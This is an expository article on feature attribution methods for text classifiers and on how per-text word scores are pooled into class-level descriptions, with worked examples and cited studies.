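# Aggregating feature attributions into class-level descriptions of text classifiers

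## What does a feature attribution say about one prediction?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless forum comments. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and inspecting the weights reveals very little about which words the program responds to. Feature attribution methods address this by giving each word in a text a score for its contribution to one prediction. Researchers then combine the scores from many texts into a class description, usually a ranked list of the words that the classifier treats as evidence for a class. People use these lists to check whether a classifier with good test results gets them for a sensible reason. Because the lists are built from scores on single texts, readers need to know what those scores measure to interpret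 them.

### How a classifier arrives at a class

The classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token: a vector, i.e. an ordered list of numbers, that stands for the token inside the network. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, used embeddings of 300 numbers in a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into twenty topics. The layers of the network combine these vectors and end in one number per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

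pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The true label is the class that the dataset's makers assigned to the text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that was right on 93.1% of a standard set of short film reviews, so its predicted class differed from the true label for about 7% of them. An attribution method works from the classifier's output and needs no label, so when it is applied to a misclassified review, it explains the mistake. It can also explain a class that the classifier did not predict. For example, Arras and colleagues scored the words of a post about space travel once for the space class and once for the medicine class.

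A feature attribution can explain either the logit or the probability of a class. Softmax makes each class's probability depend on every class's logit, so the probability of "positive" can rise only because the logit for "negative" fell. For that reason, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses logits by default.

Most published class descriptions concern encoders, a type of network whose best-known example is BERT (2018). Developers first train an encoder on a large body of text by hiding words and having the network guess them from the words on both sides, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call masked language modeling in *Speech and Language Processing*. They then add a small classification layer on top and continue training on labelled examples, typically a few thousand according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

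Chatbots use decoders, a different design that predicts the next word, but people still use encoders to classify texts. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders and decoders trained on the same data in the same way, and an encoder with 400 million weights beat a decoder with a billion on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned encoders matched or exceeded GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four tasks with fixed labels, and were much cheaper and faster. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy comparison is probably more out of date than the cost comparison.

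### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the definition of attribution that much later work uses. Let F be the output of interest and x the input, a list of n numbers. An attribution is another list of n numbers, in which the i-th number is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a second input x′, called the reference input (or, in many papers, the baseline). Blaming a cause involves comparing with a situation in which the cause is absent, and the reference input represents that situation.

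The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number moves slightly. Used as the score, it can give zero to an input that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. Between the reference x = 0 and the input x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x can be responsible. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit. A well-trained classifier can have flat regions like this where it is confident.

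Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), avoids the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the reference input to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) traces a straight line from the reference input at α = 0 to the actual text at α = 1. At each point on the line, ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for the i-th number, and the integral averages this gradient over the line. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is how much the i-th number changes from the reference input to the actual text. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

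That last agreement is no accident. For any network whose output is differentiable almost everywhere, the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They advise developers to choose a reference input on which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the prediction itself. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral in most cases, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can check whether they used enough steps by comparing the two sides of the equation.

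Completeness constrains the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists completeness as one of several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It also notes that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially. A correct sum is therefore weak evidence that each word received the right amount.

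The first complication with text is choosing the reference input, since text has no counterpart to the black image used for pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, but they conceded that no actual text has such an embedding. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) names the embedding of the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length, as the usual choice. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested zeros, the padding token, the mask token (which hides words during training), and the average of all embeddings. In each case they left the markers at the start and end of the text unchanged, so these received a score of exactly zero. Attributions are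 relative to the reference input, so changing it slightly changes what they measure.

The other complication is that IG scores single numbers inside embeddings, which mean nothing to a reader. A text of 20 tokens with embeddings of 300 numbers has 6,000 attributions. The standard remedy, which *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) states in one line, is to add up the attributions of all the numbers in a token's embedding:

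a(token) = Σ over the dimensions d of IG(token, d)

This only regroups the terms of one sum, so completeness still holds for the token scores. Adding the scores of two fragments to get one score for the word they form preserves completeness for the same reason.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied feature attribution to a classifier that predicts the type of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" scored high for a numeric answer, as expected. The word "charles" scored high for a yes/no answer, which is a quirk of the training data.

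### "Good" and "not good" by hand

A classifier small enough for pencil and paper shows what the scores mean. Suppose its logit for "positive" depends on two words only:

F = 2g − 3gn

Here g is 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and n is defined the same way for "not". A single number replaces each word's embedding. "Good" adds 2 to the output, and the product gn subtracts 3 if "not" is also present. "Not" without "good" has no effect. The reference input is g = 0, n = 0, which gives an output of 0.

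For the text "good", g = 1 and n = 0. Along the line from the reference input, g grows from 0 to 1 while n stays at 0. The gradient with respect to g is 2 − 3n, which equals 2 throughout, so "good" gets an attribution of 1 × 2 = 2. The output is also 2, as completeness requires.

For "not good", g and n both equal α at every point on the line. The gradient for g is now 2 − 3α, which starts at 2, ends at −1 and averages 0.5. The gradient for n is −3g = −3α, which runs from 0 to −3 and averages −1.5. So "good" gets 0.5 and "not" gets −1.5. These add up to −1, which equals F = 2 − 3.

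The score of 0.5 for "good" in this text combines the word's separate effect with half of its joint effect with "not". "Good" contributes 2 by itself, and the pair contributes a further −3 that occurs only when both words are present. IG splits the −3 evenly between the two words, so "good" scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

### Other attribution methods

Researchers have built class descriptions from several other methods. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes random subsets of words from the text and records the classifier's output on each shortened version. It then fits a linear model with one weight per word to those outputs, giving the most influence to the versions closest to the original. Weights are positive for words that support the class and negative for words that count against it.

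*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each word using the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP adds the words to an empty input one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the output, and averages each word's changes over every possible order. The scores can be positive or negative, and their sum plus the output expected when no word is known equals the prediction. The number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the text, so in practice software estimates the average from samples or by regression.

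Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the units that contributed to it, keeping the total constant. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Arras and colleagues applied it to text and summed the results over each word's embedding, much as with IG. LRP scores are also signed.

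The gradient norm is the simplest method. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to a token's embedding and reduces it to a single magnitude, for example the square root of the sum of its squared components, as in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Because this magnitude is never negative, it shows how sensitive the score is to the token but not whether the token counts for or against the class.

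Anchor gives a rule, while the other methods give scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a search for a small set of words whose presence keeps the prediction the same in at least 95% of the variants in which the other words change. For one sentiment classifier, the words "not bad" practically guaranteed the class "positive". Each word is either in the rule or not, so words have no positive or negative sign, and the rule gives only the class it predicts.

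On the text "not good", the small classifier from above gives the following scores for the logit of "positive":

| Method | "good" | "not" | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.5 | −1.5 | yes |
| SHAP, absent words set to 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | yes |
| LIME, all four word combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | −1.5 | yes |
| LIME, almost no weight on the empty text | −1 | −3 | yes |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 3 | no |

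LRP is missing because its scores depend on how a particular network computes F. If the classifier predicts "positive" only when the logit is above zero, the shortest Anchor rule would contain only "not", because the logit is −g when n = 1, and −g is never above zero.

The two LIME rows give "good" different signs for the same text and classifier. With almost no weight on the empty text, the linear model has to match the effect of deleting one word from "not good". Deleting "good" raises the logit from −1 to 0, so here "good" counts against "positive". With equal weights, LIME also accounts for the effect of "good" when "not" is absent. Both signs are valid, but they describe different effects, and a reader who sees only a coloured word will not know which one it shows.

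Attribution methods also disagree on trained classifiers. Bastings and colleagues used four methods to score the tokens of one film review on the same BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" ranked highest by gradient norm, lowest by LIME and by gradient multiplied by embedding, and somewhere in the middle by IG. A developer who suspected that the classifier tied actors' names to a sentiment would have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

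### What one text leaves unknown

Even with a single attribution method, a word's score in one text does not determine how the word works in another. The word "good" scores 2 in one of the texts above and 0.5 in the other, and a reader who saw only the scores for "not good" could not work out the 2. A different classifier, F = 0.5g − 1.5n, in which the two words do not interact, produces exactly the same IG scores for "not good". But for a text with "not" and without "good", the first classifier gives a logit of 0 and the second gives −1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

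In their paper on Anchor, Ribeiro and colleagues show the problem in a sentiment classifier. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in one sentence. A reader who expected the same in a second sentence would have been wrong, because the word had no such influence there. Both explanations were accurate for their own sentence, but neither showed which other sentences it applied to.

Single explanations are still useful for raising a suspicion. The LIME paper describes a classifier that separated atheism from Christianity newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are scraps of message headers. To see how general the problem was, Ribeiro and colleagues checked the training data and found that "Posting" occurred in 22% of the posts, 99% of which belonged to the atheism class. That count describes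 the data but does not show how the classifier treats the word in each of those posts.

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. If "not" gets a very high score in one pair of sentences, the classifier may have learned to predict a contradiction whenever "not" appears, or the word may just have happened to matter in this pair. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the scores of "not" in many other pairs.

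## How does explaining a class differ from explaining one prediction?

An explanation of one prediction has a single subject, but a class description can be about either the class as the classifier treats it or the class as it exists in the texts. A developer looking for shortcuts (features that predict the label in the training data but lie outside what the task should test) needs to know how the classifier treats the class, including its mistakes. A linguist who wants to know how opinion pieces differ from news reports is interested in the texts and uses the classifier only to study them. Both often work from the same kind of ranked word list.

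### The class in the classifier and the class in the texts

In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT classifier to tell Swedish parliamentary speeches by Social Democrats from those by Moderates, after removing most references to parties and politicians. It was right on 78% of the test speeches. Two people who tried the same task on 100 speeches were right on 58% and 56%, little better than guessing. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the people looked for clues about policy, while the classifier also picked up small differences in how often each party uses common words. If so, a list of what the classifier relies on could differ a lot from a political scientist's list of differences between the parties, and both could be correct.

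A word list does not show by itself whether it describes the class or the classifier. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, pooled integrated gradients (IG) scores from an encoder that sorts web pages into eight kinds, such as narrative, how-to and opinion. The fifteen highest-ranked words for opinion include "review", "feminist" and "bible", but also "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday". Opinion writers may mention weekdays more often than other writers, this collection may happen to contain many dated blog posts, or the classifier may give weekdays more weight than the texts justify.

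The same ambiguity exists within attribution methods. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. The interventional version draws the unknown values without regard to the known ones. The observational version draws values that tend to accompany the known ones. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational version still gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

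Which version is better depends on the purpose. For people whose loan applications a model had rejected, Chen and colleagues found the interventional scores much more useful, because setting the highest-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk of default far more. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational scores recovered more of the 40. Like the interventional version, IG gives zero attribution to an input the network ignores, because the gradient for that input is zero everywhere. But once a word's attributions are averaged across texts, the result depends on which texts the word occurs in.

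### What a pooled score estimates

Take a word w, a class c and a group of texts G. In its simplest form, the pooled score is:

s(w) = average of a(w, x) over the texts x in G that contain w

Here a(w, x) is the attribution of word w in text x for the output of class c. The pooled score therefore estimates how much the word contributes on average in texts from G that contain it.

For the small classifier F = 2g − 3gn, this average hides how "not" changes the effect of "good". IG gave "good" an attribution of 2 in the text "good" and 0.5 in the text "not good", so its average over both texts is 1.25, which matches neither. A different classifier that added 1.25 for every "good" and ignored "not" would give "good" the same average, although, unlike F, it would classify "not good" as positive.

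The score also changes with the mix of texts. If nine reviews contain "good" alone and a tenth contains "not good", the average rises to 1.85, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A class description always depends on the collection of texts, so two teams that describe the same classifier with different collections should expect different lists.

Because the pooled score is conditional on the word occurring, it doesn't reflect how common the word is. A word with a high attribution in two texts can therefore outrank a word that has changed the outcome of a thousand predictions.

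Estimating an average well takes many texts, so the speed of the attribution method matters far more than it does for a single prediction. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports that, for a text classifier that can decline to answer, a gradient-based method needed about 50 minutes for 1,000 explanations, while LIME would have needed roughly 80 hours. The faster method made it practical to pool hundreds of thousands of explanations.

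### Which texts go into the pool

The group G can contain the texts that the classifier assigns to the class, the texts labeled with the class, only the texts in both sets (the true positives), or only the errors. Each choice suits a different question, and the differences are easy to calculate for the small classifier.

Suppose a collection has sixteen reviews, all with the word "good". Eight of them lack "not". Their logit is 2, so the classifier calls them positive, but two of the eight have the label "negative". The other eight also contain "not". Their logit is −1, so the classifier calls them negative, but two of these have the label "positive", perhaps because they read "not just good but superb". The pooled scores for the class "positive" are then:

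| Texts in the pool | Number of texts | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 1.25 | −1.5 |
| Prediction is positive | 8 | 2 | never occurs |
| Label is positive | 8 | 1.625 | −1.5 |
| True positives | 6 | 2 | never occurs |
| Errors of both kinds | 4 | 1.25 | −1.5 |

"Not" is the only word that changes this classifier's prediction from positive to negative, yet it is missing from two of the five pools. Whenever "not" appears next to "good", the prediction becomes negative and the text drops out. This is a general problem with choosing texts by their prediction. By completeness, a text with a high output also has a high sum of attributions, so a pool of predicted positives favours texts in which the words for the class outweigh the words against it, and words that prevent the class from being predicted tend to be missing from its description.

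Pooling by label avoids this selection, but it mixes in texts that the classifier got wrong. Pooling only the errors combines two opposite mistakes. The 1.25 in the last row averages a score for "good" of 2 in the reviews that the classifier wrongly called positive and 0.5 in those it wrongly called negative. A developer who wants to understand the mistakes should pool the two kinds separately, and it also helps to compare them with the correct predictions. "Good" scores 2 in both the true positives and the false positives, so its attribution cannot explain why some of these predictions were wrong, and the cause must lie in words that the classifier ignores.

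Rönnqvist and colleagues pool attributions from true positives only, and in their final setting they also require a predicted probability above 0.7. They note that the method could use false predictions instead for error analysis. Using only true positives suits a study of what well-recognised examples have in common, but it leaves few examples when the classifier does badly. For the class "spoken", where the F1 score (a measure that combines missed texts and false alarms) averaged 26%, no word passed their stability filter. They think the small number of texts is the likely reason. But the class "lyrical", with slightly fewer texts and an average F1 score of 82%, still produced a full list of keywords, so a shortage of true positives seems a better explanation.

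Saynova and colleagues also start from correct predictions, and mention that a user could choose incorrect or borderline ones instead. They draw both parties' word lists from one pool of correctly classified speeches, and the sign of a word's LIME score determines which list it joins. A word on the Moderates' list may therefore come from a Social Democrat's speech, where it counted against the prediction. The Swedish word for "the budget bill" is on both lists. Averaging over all speeches would have combined its positive and negative scores into one number and hidden that the word can count toward either party.

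Pooling over smaller groups of texts can bring a class description closer to the individual predictions. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) studies classifiers that detect machine-written text in conversations. It compared phrases pooled over the whole dataset with phrases pooled separately for each dialogue act, which is the function of an utterance, such as asking a question. A deletion test measured how far the classifier's output fell when up to twenty of the top-ranked phrases were removed from a text. Pooling by dialogue act gave larger drops for every dataset, class and pooling formula. The differences were statistically significant, though this does not show that they were large. Pooling by dialogue act also produces more lists to read.

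### Completeness for a whole class

Completeness holds for each text separately, so adding up the equations for all the texts in a pool gives a class-level version:

Σₓ Σᵢ aᵢ(x) = Σₓ [F(x) − F(x′)]

Here x runs over the texts, i runs over the tokens of each text, and F is the output for the same class throughout. The terms on the left can be grouped by word instead of by text. If the word w occurs n(w) times in the pool and s(w) is its average attribution per occurrence, then:

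Σ over all words w of n(w) × s(w) = Σₓ [F(x) − F(x′)]

This holds for the texts "good" and "not good". "Good" contributes 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 and "not" contributes 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5, for a total of 1. The two outputs are 2 and −1 and the reference output is 0, so the right-hand side is also 1. Without the counts, the two pooled scores add up to −0.25, which doesn't correspond to anything in the classifier.

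A developer can use this equality to calculate what share of the class's total output a word list accounts for. The share can be negative or exceed 100%. Here, "good" contributes 2.5 and "not" contributes −1.5, so "good" accounts for 250% of the total of 1.

Published methods often give up the equality for other benefits. Rönnqvist and colleagues divide the attributions in each text by their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the text "good" the norm is 2, so the attribution becomes 1. For "not good" it is √(0.25 + 2.25) ≈ 1.58, so "good" gets 0.32 and "not" gets −0.95. The total is now about 0.37 instead of 1. The equality fails because each text has its own divisor. Dividing everything in the pool by one common number would preserve it, since both sides would shrink by the same factor. After normalising, a text to which the classifier barely reacts counts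 as much as one with a very large output. If a text has only one non-zero attribution, that attribution always becomes 1 or −1, even if it started at 0.01.

Keeping only the top words of each text breaks the equality more obviously, because the sum no longer includes the discarded attributions. If we keep one word per text, "not good" contributes the 0.5 for "good" but not the −1.5 for "not". The pooled total becomes 2.5, as if the classifier had classified both texts as positive. Rönnqvist and colleagues keep the 20 highest-scoring words per text to reduce noise. In a long text, most of these words will favour the class. When the tokenizer splits a word into fragments, they also use the highest fragment score, although completeness requires the sum.

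Normalising is also justified, because it prevents a few texts with huge attributions from dominating the list. But after these steps the scores can only rank words, and no longer measure how much of the output each word contributed.

### What an average leaves out

It is very common for developers to rank features by average attribution. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers in 2020 about how they used explanation tools. All ten used rankings of features by mean absolute attribution, which several popular tools provide, although the interviews were not specifically about rankings. The developers used the rankings to check whether a model looked sensible, decide what to examine next and explain the model to colleagues. Several knew that the mean could mislead, for instance about rare features with a large influence.

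Seven of the ten then took part in a second study. Each received either a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, or a model that predicts the risk of death from health data. They first saw the usual ranking, and then four rankings side by side:

| Statistic | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | Average influence, in either direction | Capital gain ranks third for income |
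| Range (highest minus lowest) | Strong influence on at least a few cases, often outliers or data errors | Capital loss moves from eighth place to second |
| Typical range (95th percentile minus 5th) | Strong influence on a sizeable group | White blood cell count ranks high in the health model, red blood cell count does not |
| Frequency in the top three | How often a feature is among the most influential for a case | Capital gain reaches the top three for 20% of people, weekly working hours for 34% |

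The mean is a poor guide to typical cases, as the rows on capital gain show. Capital gain had a mean absolute attribution of 0.73, against 0.43 for working hours, yet working hours was the most important feature for more people. One participant noticed that the rankings disagreed and traced capital gain's high position to outliers. Another looked into a feature in the health data and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is so unrealistic that it suggested missing or mistyped values.

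Seeing several rankings made the participants less certain that they understood the model. One no longer knew which ranking to trust, and another said the exercise had "broadened my confidence intervals". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this because they considered the single ranking too simple. They did not test whether the participants' answers became more accurate, and seven experienced developers are a small sample. Several participants also doubted they would have time for four rankings in their normal work.

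Both datasets were tables in which every person has a value for every feature, whereas most words are absent from most documents. A word that occurs in 1% of the texts cannot reach the top three in more than 1% of them, however strongly it affects the classifier's predictions. The statistics would need adapting to serve the same purposes for a text classifier.

Even a feature at the bottom of a ranking can affect the model's output. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function of two features whose data points form a ring. One feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, so its mean absolute value is also zero, although the function clearly depends on it. This can happen because the usual form of SHAP combines feature values from different data points. Some of these combinations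 fall outside the ring, where the function can take values that cancel the feature's effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average score does justify dropping a feature if each column of the table is shuffled separately before the scores are computed. For text, the equivalent would be to score random mixtures of words. They built their counterexample on purpose, so it does not show how often trained classifiers behave this way. But it means that a pooled score of zero does not prove that a word has no effect.

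Okeson and colleagues also warn of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about one case from an average over a group. The classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which uses the 1930 US census. About 10% of foreign-born residents aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3% of native-born residents. Among individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy therefore had a positive correlation, of 0.118. Across the 48 states, however, the share of foreign-born residents and the share of illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.526. Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than native-born residents.

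Robinson explains that the percentages of immigrants and illiterate residents in a state do not determine how many of its illiterate residents were immigrants. Similarly, a word's pooled score does not determine its attributions in individual texts, or even their signs. If a word scores −0.1 in nine texts and 2 in a tenth, averaging gives a pooled score of 0.11. The word then looks like weak evidence for the class, even though it counted against the class in nine of the ten texts.

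People also make the opposite mistake of drawing conclusions about a whole model from attributions for single cases. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites earlier user studies in which people did this, and presents a study of inferences in both directions. Showing the cases next to the list partly helps. Saynova and colleagues print passages containing a listed word, with twenty words of context on either side. A reader can then see, for example, that Social Democrats used "labour market policy" when calling for new measures. This works for rare words, but common words such as "also" appear in too many passages for anyone to read them all.

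### Measuring how far a generalisation holds

If a reader is going to generalise from attributions anyway, it would be useful to know how often the generalisation is right. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, developed a way to measure this. Their framework, ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), requires the reader to write the generalisation down as a rule. A rule consists of a condition, which selects the words it applies to, and a range, in which their attributions should lie. Three numbers then describe its quality:

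- coverage = share of all word occurrences that the rule applies to
- validity = share of those occurrences whose attribution lies in the range
- sharpness = 1 − probability that the attribution of a random word lies in the range

ExSum measures sharpness as well as validity because a rule can be made valid just by widening its range. On a scale from −1 to 1, a rule with a range from −1 to 1 is always valid but useless. To draw a random word, ExSum first picks a text and then a word in it, so long texts don't count for more than short ones.

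The main example uses film reviews and a classifier based on RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019. In one review that the classifier correctly called positive, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.479, the highest in the text. This does not mean that the classifier generally gives high scores to very positive words. Stated as a rule, that claim would be that words rated more positive than "memorable" in the dataset's sentiment ratings have a score between 0.479 and 1. The rule covers 1.6% of word occurrences. Its sharpness is 99.8%, because only 0.2% of all words score that high, but its validity is 3.1%, so it is wrong for about 97 out of every 100 words it covers.

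To reach a validity of 90.4%, the range has to start at −0.01. This lowers sharpness to 28.6%, meaning that a random word would land in the wider range 71.4% of the time. The wider range supports only a weaker version of the original insight, that very positive words rarely have a clearly negative score.

Zhou and colleagues went on to write nine rules that together cover every word. They used 300 sentences to set the ranges, aiming for a validity of about 90%, and 1,910 other sentences to test the result. These are four of the rules, with the values from the 300 sentences:

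| Words | Range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Negations | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Function words such as "the" and "of" | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |

Strongly negative adjectives generalise much better than strongly positive words, so a word list for the negative class would probably be more dependable. A range of −0.05 to 0.05 was valid for only 64% of function words, although these should hardly matter for sentiment. Their scores lean positive, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the way SHAP hides words: hiding function words makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier scores ungrammatical sentences more negatively.

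On the test sentences, the nine rules had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%, so random attributions would have fitted them about 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this a crude understanding, and it took them about three hours to reach. The usual shortcut of looking at a few examples did worse. They simulated a reader who starts with an expectation and adjusts it after seeing some explanations. Going from 10 random sentences to 30 did not help, with validity moving from 71% to 66% for positive words and from 56% to 57% for function words.

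All these figures describe the attributions. If SHAP misrepresents the classifier, a valid and sharp rule can still be wrong about what the classifier does.

The framework also allows a fairly direct test of word averages, the core of most class descriptions. Zhou and colleagues took a BERT classifier that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and computed each word's average LIME score in 500 question pairs. They then predicted that the word's score in other pairs would fall within a range around that average. In about 40,000 new pairs, 82.3% of word occurrences were words that had an average, and the prediction was valid for 84.4% of these. Eleven hand-written rules with almost the same sharpness covered every occurrence and were valid for 90.0%, compared with about 71% expected by chance.

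The averages carried over to new texts to some extent, but a few rules about context outperformed more than 2,000 separate word averages. Most of the eleven rules depend on the predicted class. One rule is that a word appearing in both questions should have similar scores in each. Reaching 90% validity required a margin of 0.07 when the classifier predicted that the questions differ in meaning, and 0.18 when it predicted the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that "different" is the classifier's default and that changing a word rarely alters it, while a prediction of "same" requires every part of both questions to fit. Comparing two questions depends heavily on context, so word averages may work better in tasks such as sentiment or topic classification, where single words carry more of the meaning.

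## How are attributions from many texts combined into one score per word and class?

Pooling reduces thousands of attributions to one number per word and class. Before applying the pooling formula, developers choose how to combine the attributions of a word's fragments, whether to rescale the attributions in each text, and whether to keep their signs. These choices get less attention than the formula, and papers tend to put them in an appendix, but each can change the order of words in the final list.

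### From fragments to words

Tokenizers split uncommon words. *More Than Words* (2021) gives the example of "ailments", which becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents". If these fragments have attributions of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, their sum is −0.2, their average is about −0.07 and their maximum is 0.5. Whether "ailments" counts for or against the class therefore depends on the merging rule.

Papers combine the scores of a word's fragments by taking the sum, the average or the maximum. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums SHAP values to preserve their additivity, so a word's contribution is the total of its fragments' contributions. *More Than Words* takes the average, which gives a word in three fragments a third of the score it would get as a single token with the same total effect. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, as Rönnqvist and colleagues do. This makes sense for *Learning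 to Explain* because it compares the scores with words that people marked as important, so all that matters is whether some part of a word stood out. The maximum is riskier for a class description because it ignores fragments that count against the class. It also slightly inflates the scores of rare words, which tokenizers split most often, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than a single noisy score.

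A similar choice arises one step earlier, when the attributions for the dimensions of a token's embedding are combined into one token score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm. The mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it keeps the sign and ranks tokens in the same order as the sum. The L2 norm is never negative, so it loses the sign, and no later step can recover it. For example, attributions of 0.3 and −0.3 have a mean of 0 but an L2 norm of 0.42.

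Methods that change the input can change whole words, which avoids having to merge the scores of word fragments. For speech classifiers, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that changing whole words gave much more reliable scores on word-based tasks than scoring short stretches of sound and then merging the scores. Text fragments are much coarser than these stretches of sound, so the benefit for text may be smaller.

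### Scaling each text

Attributions from different texts are not on a common scale. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that the size of a LIME weight depends on how many words the explanation contains and on the probability it explains. They suspect that a word's importance relative to the rest of its text is more informative than its raw weight, but their own formulas, together called GALE, use raw weights.

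Rönnqvist and colleagues do rescale, dividing by the L2 norm of each text:

a′(w, x) = a(w, x) / √(Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²)

The division weights all texts about equally and breaks completeness. It also makes attributions depend on text length. If a text has four tokens with equal attributions, each becomes 0.5. If it has 400, each becomes 0.05. Words that mostly occur in short texts therefore move up the ranking.

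Another option is to weaken the influence of unusual documents during pooling, so that a few of them don't distort the average. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) aims to do this for a classifier that screens patient records for signs of undiagnosed HIV. It pools word scores over patients with a modified form of TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from text search that accounts for how many documents contain a word.

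### Keeping or dropping the sign

*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies a classifier for detecting dementia, reports two averages for each word. If the word w occurs N times and its attributions are a₁ to a_N, they are:

mean signed attribution = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ

mean absolute attribution = (1/N) Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The signed mean shows whether the word tends to support or oppose the prediction, and the absolute mean shows how strongly it acts in either direction. A word with attributions of 0.5 and −0.5 has a signed mean of 0 and an absolute mean of 0.5. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) instead takes the absolute value of the signed mean, which lowers the scores of features whose sign varies. It uses the scores to select which measurements to keep, which depends only on whether a feature matters.

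A class description also needs the sign of each attribution. Suppose a review calls the plot dull but the acting superb, and the classifier labels it positive. If "dull" has an attribution of −0.6, pooling absolute values over all reviews predicted positive counts it as 0.6, and "dull" may end up in the description of the positive class.

Dropping the sign also favours common words. Suppose the attributions for "the" are just noise, alternating between 0.02 and −0.02. Over 100 texts, the signed attributions cancel out, while the absolute ones add up to 2.0. The pooling formulas of LIME and GALE all use absolute values, which helps explain why function words are such a problem for them.

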